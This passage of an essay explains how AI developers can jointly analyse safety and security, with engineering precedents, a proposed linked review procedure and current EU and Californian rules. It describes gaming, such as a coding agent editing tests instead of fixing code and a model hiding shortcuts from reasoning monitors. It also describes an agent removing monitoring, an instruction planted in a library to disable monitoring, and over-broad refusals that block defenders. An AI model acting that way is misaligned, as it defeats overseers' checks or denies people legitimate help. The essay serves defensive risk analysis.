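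However, the researchers found no incident data linking these searches to accidents, and the searches also help safety. Someone looking for a hidden weapon may notice that a life jacket is missing or a seat is broken. The same measure can therefore involve both antagonism and mutual reinforcement, which makes a simple count of conflicts misleading.

The study's ratings are based largely on expert judgement, and it examined only how security affects safety, not the reverse. The detailed assessments are in a restricted annex because they contain sensitive information. This is itself a conflict between security and safety, because keeping useful information from attackers also prevents outsiders from checking the safety findings.

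### Four conflicts that engineers keep meeting

**Failing open or failing locked.** Designers must decide what a barrier does when it loses power. The A320's cockpit door unlocks but stays closed, so people can get through in an emergency. In many buildings, a fire alarm releases the locks on the exits. Kolb and colleagues point out that an intruder can exploit this by setting off the alarm. If the doors stayed locked, a false alarm wouldn't open them for an intruder, but a real fire could kill people.

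A password protects a patient's medical records from strangers, but it also delays a doctor who needs to check for allergies before treating an unconscious patient. Hospitals can offer an emergency override that records who used it and why. This helps the doctor and may deter curious employees, but an employee who isn't deterred will already have seen the records by the time anyone reviews the log.

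**Fast patching or certified stability.** Suppose someone publishes a vulnerability in a railway's certified signalling software. The supplier can write a patch in two days, but testing it for safety takes six weeks. Until testing is finished, the railway must run either the old software, which attackers know how to exploit, or the patched software, whose effects on the signals haven't been fully tested. Johnson and Kelly observe that several patches can appear during a single joint analysis, so this problem may recur before engineers have finished dealing with it.

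Networked sensors can warn a power plant's engineers that a pump is overheating, but each connection is also a possible way in for an intruder. A plant without any connections would be harder to attack from outside, though its staff might not discover the overheating pump until it failed.

### What is documented for AI

The best evidence of a similar conflict in AI involves a model's written reasoning, which can be used to monitor it. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

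Someone who checked only the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement. The penalty had damaged the information people need to tell whether such a penalty works. A factory that fines workers for every accident they report can have the same problem, because it may get fewer reports without having fewer accidents. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

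This was a conflict between two safety measures, since no attacker was involved. Security could suffer too, because a monitor that looks for signs of manipulation by an outsider also relies on the agent's reasoning.

The AISI test of Mythos 5 is closer to a conflict between security and safety. Governments measure models' hacking ability partly because criminals could misuse it. Testers can't tell how well a model could attack if it refuses to, so they have a reason to remove its safeguards, as AISI did. Removing them made an unintended attack more likely, even though the test was intended to help protect people from attacks.

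Model updates provide partial evidence of a third conflict. Attempted attacks fell sharply between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, which shows how outdated a safety evaluation can become after an update. This change was an improvement, but a later version could just as well be worse in a way that nobody has retested.

That comparison does not show that a hurried security fix has made a model less safe, but one could. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, and the developer can retrain the model against it in two days but needs two weeks for a full safety evaluation. The developer would face the same choice as the railway, but it would be harder because retraining may change the model's behaviour in unrelated tasks, whereas a software engineer can often see which parts of a program a correction touches.

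### What is plausible for AI

Other conflicts follow from how AI systems work, but the case for them here rests on reasoning and not on recorded incidents.

A shutdown control may give an attacker a way to cause harm. If any nurse can stop the hospital's medication agent, staff can react quickly to a wrong dose. But someone who steals a nurse's password can also stop it, and patients may then wait for urgent medicines. Requiring two senior managers to approve a shutdown would make sabotage harder, but it would also make a real emergency more dangerous because staff would take longer to stop the agent. The right choice depends on what happens after the agent stops. Halting an agent that writes code may delay work by a few hours, whereas halting the medication agent is safe only if pharmacists can take over.

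Refusals can block people who are trying to prevent harm. A model that won't discuss poisons may hinder a murderer, but also a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets. A security specialist may ask the same question as a criminal about how a malicious program works. Suppose 990 of 1,000 such questions come from defenders and ten from attackers. A filter that blocks 90% of the attackers and only 10% of the defenders will stop nine attackers and 99 defenders. The filter may still be worth having if one successful attack would do enormous damage, but a developer that counts only the attackers it stops will overlook the defenders it blocks.

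Logs of what an agent did help people investigate accidents and attacks, but they may also contain the private data that security is supposed to protect. The hospital's logs would include diagnoses and prescriptions. Deleting logs quickly would limit what a thief could steal, but some problems are discovered only much later. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after three months, it might never have discovered the Opus 4.6 incident, which it found after seven months.

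Safety disclosures can also help attackers and competitors. One developer's disclosure of a 30-minute monitoring delay is useful to researchers such as Carlucci and colleagues, but an attacker could use it to plan an intrusion that finishes in 20 minutes. Anthropic's explanation that training on impossible tasks seemed to make Mythos 5 less usable is valuable to safety researchers, but it could also save a rival an expensive experiment. Because the benefit of publishing the monitoring delay is documented and the harm is only possible, there is reason to publish such findings with the exploitable details removed rather than withhold them.

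### Finding conflicts in a joint review

To help engineers notice conflicts early, Pereira, Hirata and colleagues propose in *Towards combined safety and security constraints analysis* that the safety and security teams first agree on which losses to prevent, then analyse the system separately and meet to compare their constraints. Their example is a revolving door with a metal detector at the entrance to a bank.

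Each constraint has four parts: who acts, whether they must or must not act, what the action is, and in which circumstances. This lets a program compare the constraints. The safety team had twelve and the security team had ten, which gives 120 pairs. The program flagged a conflict between the safety constraint that the guard must unlock the door in an emergency and the security constraint that the door must never unlock in an emergency.

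Pereira and colleagues suggest either redesigning the system or making the constraints more precise. For the bank, they made the constraints more precise by distinguishing between the door's two lanes. In an emergency, the system blocks the entry lane and the guard controls the exit lane. This lets people leave a burning building without letting an armed robber use the emergency to get in, although firefighters would need another entrance.

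The method should work for explicit rules about AI agents. One team might write that the hospital must keep all transcripts for a year, and another that it must not keep patients' names for more than a month. A program could flag the conflict, and the teams might agree to replace the names with codes after a month.

Comparing the measures on paper would be less likely to reveal Google's problem, because "penalise shortcuts" and "read the model's reasoning" do not contradict each other. They came into conflict because of how the model changed in training. The cockpit rules had a similar weakness. "Keep intruders out" and "let the crew in if the pilot is unconscious" are compatible until a conscious pilot uses the lock against the crew. Joint reviewers therefore also have to consider how a person or a model might respond to each measure. For AI, developers may have to run an experiment to find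 out.

### Priority rules

When two aims can't both be met, engineers can decide in advance which one prevails. In the cockpit, the pilot's lock switch overrides the emergency code. A fixed rule is quick and predictable, which matters when people have only seconds to act. But the designers have to judge which danger is greater, and if their judgement is wrong or outdated, the rule will fail in the cases they discounted.

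AI developers can use such rules for individual commands, but a general rule that safety always comes first would not help much, because in the hospital either stopping the agent or letting it continue can be the safe choice. A more useful rule would let any nurse block a single order immediately but require a pharmacist to confirm before anyone stops the whole service. Someone with a stolen password could then do only limited damage. The hospital would still need to review the rule whenever it gave the agent new tasks, much as European regulators returned to the two-person rule after new incidents.

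### Redesign that serves both aims

The best solution is often a different measure that removes the conflict, such as the fire door. For monitoring links, engineers can install a data diode, which physically allows information to travel in only one direction. The power plant's staff can receive temperature readings through the link, but an intruder can't send commands back through it. However, the staff also can't use it to make remote repairs.

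A developer could similarly copy an agent's logs to a store that the agent can add to but not read or change. This would protect the evidence from a misbehaving agent or an outsider who has taken control of the agent. It wouldn't protect patients' privacy, because someone must still be able to read the logs.

Isolating a test network is another redesign that transfers well to AI, because it lets testers remove a model's safety filters without endangering outsiders. However, the tests may be less realistic, since a closed network can leave out services that a real attacker would use.

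Applying a security measure earlier can sometimes reduce its conflict with safety. EASA's *Certification Processes and Key Interdependencies* reports that preventive security measures on the ground seem to be more efficient than additional design standards for aircraft. Screening at the airport can stop a weapon from reaching the cockpit without creating the risk that a locked door keeps a pilot out. An AI developer could likewise verify that a customer is a security specialist before providing a model with fewer restrictions, instead of inferring the customer's purpose from each question. Defenders would then meet fewer refusals, but their accounts would attract thieves, so the developer would have to protect those accounts better than ordinary ones.

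Google's policy of not penalising written reasoning also separates two functions, because it leaves the reasoning available as a source of information. But when the reasoning reveals a bad habit, the developer has to correct it by some other means, then check the model's actions as well as its words to see whether the correction worked.

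## Should AI developers merge the analyses, link them or keep them apart?

A developer that wants to find mixed pathways and conflicts between measures has to choose one of three arrangements familiar from engineering: a unified analysis, linked analyses that exchange results, or separate analyses.

### Leveson's argument for one analysis

Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, argues that the overlap between the two fields depends on how people define them, so people should choose the definitions that best help to prevent losses. She prefers a definition that the American defence industry developed after the Second World War, in which safety is freedom from accidents and an accident is any undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss. The loss may be a death, pollution, a failed mission or a damaged reputation. Because the definition does not mention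 causes, it includes security.

On this view, a separate security analysis would repeat most of the work, because analysts who have already found a dangerous command, as in the Stuxnet example, only need to add an adversary to its possible causes. Leveson reports that about a hundred comparisons have all favoured her approach over traditional ones, but gives no details.

In 2004 the German computer scientist Andreas Pfitzmann gave a talk called *Why Safety and Security should and will merge*, with cars as his example. Carmakers have since chosen to link separate safety and security analyses instead.

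Carlucci and colleagues recommend that AI developers add system-level hazard analysis to their tests of models. Their list of losses includes theft of intellectual property, usually a security matter, and loss of control over the company's code. They trace both to the same hazard, safeguards that do not match the model's abilities. This is good evidence that safety and security teams can share a starting point, but weaker evidence for merging everything that follows, because Carlucci and colleagues considered ordinary security failures only where these could contribute to loss of control.

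### Separate definitions and tools

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two fields by intent. AI safety deals with unintended harm, including harm from misaligned objectives, and AI security deals with deliberate attacks. They illustrate the difference with checksums, such as those in a car's internal network, which protect messages against noise but not against an attacker who can recalculate the checksum.

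They expect clear boundaries to help funders divide money, researchers choose methods and legislators write suitable rules. A medical AI system may be well protected against data theft and still give biased diagnoses, which better encryption would not correct.

*Safety Versus Security* gives an organisational reason for keeping the terms apart. If a language has only one word for safety and security, a manager might refuse to fund security work because they believe "Seguridad is already funded", or assume that someone with the word in their job title is responsible for everything. A developer that merged its safety and security teams under the name "AI safety" could make the same mistakes.

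In practice, AI companies also tend to divide the work. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies, describes three stages of threat modelling at Anthropic. The company first asks whether a model's abilities could make catastrophic scenarios possible, then how an adversary could misuse the deployed model, and then which security safeguards it needs.

Dividing safety from security by intent does not work well for AI agents. Suppose a coding agent has to make its program pass a set of tests, and it edits the tests instead of fixing the program. Nobody is attacking the company, so this is a safety problem by Lin and colleagues' definition. But the agent has done to the tests what the enemy does to Alice's checksum, and a security engineer's remedy would be to keep the tests where the agent cannot change them.

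Lin and colleagues want the fields to work together. They describe how an attack can cause an accident, and how repairing a safety flaw can give attackers a new way in. They call for unified risk management, with mixed teams and monitoring for both malfunctions and intrusions. Their paper therefore supports separate definitions and tools much more than separate analyses.

### Specialists who exchange results

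Johnson and Kelly try to keep the benefits of specialisation without isolating safety and security specialists from each other. They doubt that someone trained in one field can judge effects in the other, and cite the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know little about a subject to overestimate how well they understand it. For example, a safety engineer may be confident in a safety argument only because they don't see how an attacker would defeat it.

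In the framework, the safety and security teams structure their arguments the same way. Each must define its requirements, preserve their intent as engineers break them down into details, show that the system meets them, and deal with any new problems the software introduces. Each must also provide stronger evidence where the software contributes more to the risk. The shared structure lets the teams link their records, so that updating a vulnerability's entry also updates the entries for every hazard that depends on it.

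Linking the analyses is the most sensible choice for AI developers, provided the teams do the first steps together. All the specialists need to know which losses matter and which commands could cause them. But security engineers, safety engineers and researchers who study models' behaviour bring different knowledge to the search for causes, and one method is unlikely to draw on all of it equally well.

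### A linked procedure for an AI developer

Suppose a developer uses an AI agent to write its internal software, as in the case Carlucci and colleagues analysed. Safety engineers, security engineers and the researchers who test the agent's behaviour first agree on losses and hazards. One hazard might be that the monitoring software no longer records everything the agent does.

The safety and security teams draw a control structure and a data flow diagram together, so that they don't overlook stored weights or user data. Carlucci and colleagues' diagram has a single box for safety and security oversight. The developer should split this box in two, because otherwise the diagram can't show whether the teams tell each other what they know.

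The whole group then identifies unsafe control actions, such as the agent making a change that switches off part of the monitoring. At this point the specialists separate, and each team lists the causes it knows how to find:

- The safety engineers consider an employee who mistakenly adds the monitoring files to those the agent may edit without review.
- The security engineers consider an outsider who hides an instruction to disable monitoring in a public software library that the agent reads.
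- The behaviour researchers consider an agent that has to speed up a slow program, finds that monitoring is slowing it down, and removes the monitoring.

The teams meet again to look for causes that do harm only in combination. For example, the hidden instruction achieves nothing if a careful reviewer has to approve every edit to the monitoring files, and the mistaken permission does no harm until something leads the agent to use it. If the three lists contain six, five and four causes, there are (6 × 5) + (6 × 4) + (5 × 4) = 74 pairs of causes from different lists, which the teams could review in about two and a half hours at two minutes each. There are also 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 combinations of three, so the teams might examine only those that contain a worrying pair.

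Next, each team rates its own causes. The safety engineers can count how often employees have granted permissions by mistake. The security engineers can rate how easy it would be to plant the instruction. The behaviour researchers can report how often the agent removed monitoring in tests, along with the model version and test conditions. All three teams use the same severity scale, but they do not convert their other ratings into a common number. Johnson and Kelly warn that a single measure for safety and security would discard too much information about uncertainty.

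The developer can set a limit on each scale and require a control whenever a severe scenario exceeds any of them. A combined scenario keeps the ratings of all its parts. Keeping the ratings separate avoids false precision, but someone still has to decide whether to spend the developer's last $100,000 on addressing the hidden instruction or the mistaken permission, and record the reasons.

Finally, the teams review the proposed controls for conflicts. The security engineers may want to keep the monitoring rules secret, while the safety engineers want code reviewers to know the rules so that reviewers can spot a dangerous edit. The behaviour researchers might ask whether the agent would learn to avoid whatever the monitor looks for, and the teams may need an experiment to find out.

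| Step | Precedent in engineering | What is new for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on losses and draw one control structure | STPA-Sec | The diagram has to include the people who train the model |
| List causes separately | Carmakers' separate hazard and threat analyses | A third list, for the agent's tendencies |
| Look for combinations | Attack-fault trees | Causes from three lists instead of two |
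| Rate causes separately | Bow-tie diagrams with separate levels for accidents and attacks | A measured rate that may apply only to one model under certain conditions |
| Review conflicts together | The comparison of constraints for a bank's revolving door | Experiments on how the model responds to a measure |
| Connect the records | Johnson and Kelly's framework | Updates whenever the model or its tools change |

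Engineers have used or proposed most of these steps, but in different projects. No AI developer appears to have published a trial of the whole procedure. The new parts mostly concern the agent's tendencies, which are the hardest to measure.

### Obstacles to adoption

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses "risk modelling" for what many AI researchers call "threat modelling", because that term has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. A joint team can reduce confusion over terms by describing losses and commands in ordinary language, for example "the agent switches off monitoring".

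A deeper disagreement is about how much protection is enough. In *Five Major Reasons Why Safety and Security Haven't Married (Yet)*, Amorim, Schneider and colleagues (2015) list this as one of the five, along with the familiar problems of intention, quantification and change over time. They observe that engineers must reduce an unacceptable safety risk whatever the circumstances, whereas companies traditionally treat security as a business decision. Menon and Vidalis find a similar difference in law. Operators of essential services must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures but, within legal limits, can decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

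In the monitoring example, the mistaken permission and the hidden instruction contribute to the same loss, so it would make little sense to require protection against one whatever the cost, but against the other only if the budget allows. The developer should decide which standard applies to each loss before the analysis starts.

Security engineers may not want to tell dozens of colleagues about a weakness they haven't yet fixed. They can often share the consequence without the method. The safety engineers need to know that an outsider could change the agent's instructions, but usually not how. Johnson and Kelly's framework includes steps for restricting what the teams share.

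Carlucci and colleagues propose two levels of disclosure outside the company. The public would see totals or redacted figures, and an independent auditor would receive the full operational data in confidence. The auditor could then check, for example, whether the developer responds to alerts quickly enough, without attackers learning how long they have before a response.

**Expert time.** Johnson and Kelly mention an established method for weighing up software designs that typically takes four days. With nine specialists, a review of that length would take 36 working days of staff time. A company that trains frontier models can spare that time, but security teams are often small, and the same few people may have to attend every review. Holding fixed meetings with a limited agenda and leaving the separate lists to the specialists would help. The developer could also start with one high-risk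 use, such as an agent that can edit monitoring software, before extending the procedure to others.

A developer may replace its model within months, before the safety and security teams have finished analysing it. The teams can keep much of the control structure and most of their list of losses, since stolen weights, for example, are a loss whichever model the company uses. They will have to repeat the tests of the agent's behaviour, and can use the connected records to find which conclusions depended on the old results. Giving the agent a new tool requires a wider review because the tool adds commands to the control structure.

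Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance. According to Amorim and colleagues, existing safety standards assume that engineers designing a system fully know how people will use it. They were writing about machines that connect to one another while in use, but the assumption is even less realistic for general-purpose models. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A model's capabilities also depend on its instructions and on the tools and software that other companies connect to it.

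One response is to analyse commands instead of uses. A developer can't predict every task that customers will give an agent, but it can list the commands the agent can issue, such as editing a file, sending an email or making a payment, and ask when each would be dangerous. This works less well for a chatbot that only writes text, because its one command is to send an answer, and whether the answer is dangerous depends on who reads it and why.

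Developers and their customers can also divide the analysis. Amorim and colleagues describe modular certificates that hold only under stated conditions, which someone checks when combining the parts of a system. An AI developer might state that its agent is suitable for handling email if a separate program checks every recipient. A hospital that installed the agent would have to confirm that it had such a program. This works only if the developer knows which conditions matter.

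Amorim and colleagues' fifth reason is the use of ready-made parts. Safety engineers like widely used components because their faults are well known, but an attacker who finds a weakness in one can exploit it wherever it is installed. Similarly, a hospital that uses a popular AI model can learn from mistakes that other customers have reported, but a prompt that gets past the model's restrictions at a bank may also work at the hospital. The developer therefore has to tell customers about both reported mistakes and successful attacks.

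In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers usually rely instead on capability thresholds, which trigger added safeguards when a model can perform certain dangerous tasks. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds often leave out the circumstances that determine whether harm occurs. For example, an agent with permission to edit the right file can switch off monitoring without exceptional ability. A joint analysis could therefore reveal a severe scenario that crosses none of the developer's thresholds, and the developer would need a rule for acting on it.

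### What rules and standards require at the end of 2026

The EU Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Safety and Security chapter applies to the most advanced models, and its drafters expected only about five to 15 companies to need it. These companies have to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they develop scenarios, evaluate the model, describe how the harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity.

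The Code organises the analysis by risk. Misuse appears mainly under weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and misalignment mainly under loss of control. The chapter does not explicitly require developers to consider whether a malicious person and a misaligned model could together cause a loss that neither would cause alone.

Several provisions nevertheless leave room for that question. The European Commission defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that may cause the risk alone or in combination with others. Developers have to decide whether each risk is acceptable and whether the overall risk is acceptable. They must also test whether their safety measures withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

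The Code comes closest to a joint analysis where it deals with stolen weights. Its definition of exfiltration covers a transfer by an unauthorised person, by the model itself, or by both. Its list of insider threats also includes sabotage by models. A security team that follows the Code therefore has to protect the weights from the company's own AI as well as from thieves and dishonest employees.

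Developers have to repeat the full assessment before they release a deliberate change that undermines their reasons for considering a model acceptable. For their most capable models, they also have to update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions. A developer could have its teams exchange results on each of these occasions.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, including loss of control. Developers can choose their method of analysis, so they are not required to analyse misuse and loss of control together. According to Carlucci and colleagues, neither SB 53 nor the EU Code defines loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight. A template by the evaluation organisation METR (2025) marks which parts of a framework come from the Code and which from SB 53,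 so a developer can cover both in one document.

Technical standards provide even less guidance. Ziosi and colleagues note that existing AI risk management standards, such as ISO/IEC 23894, mainly address narrow-purpose systems. In June 2026 Carlucci and colleagues found no established risk management standard for general-purpose AI. IEC 63187, still in preparation, takes a more modern approach and isn't tied to a particular technology, but they report that it is not expected to meet all the challenges of advanced AI.

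Joint analysis could still become a requirement in practice without a change to the EU Code, because companies that sign it commit to using risk modelling methods that are at least state of the art. If a trial showed that linked teams find serious scenarios that separate teams miss, a company that kept its teams apart would have to explain why its method still met that commitment.
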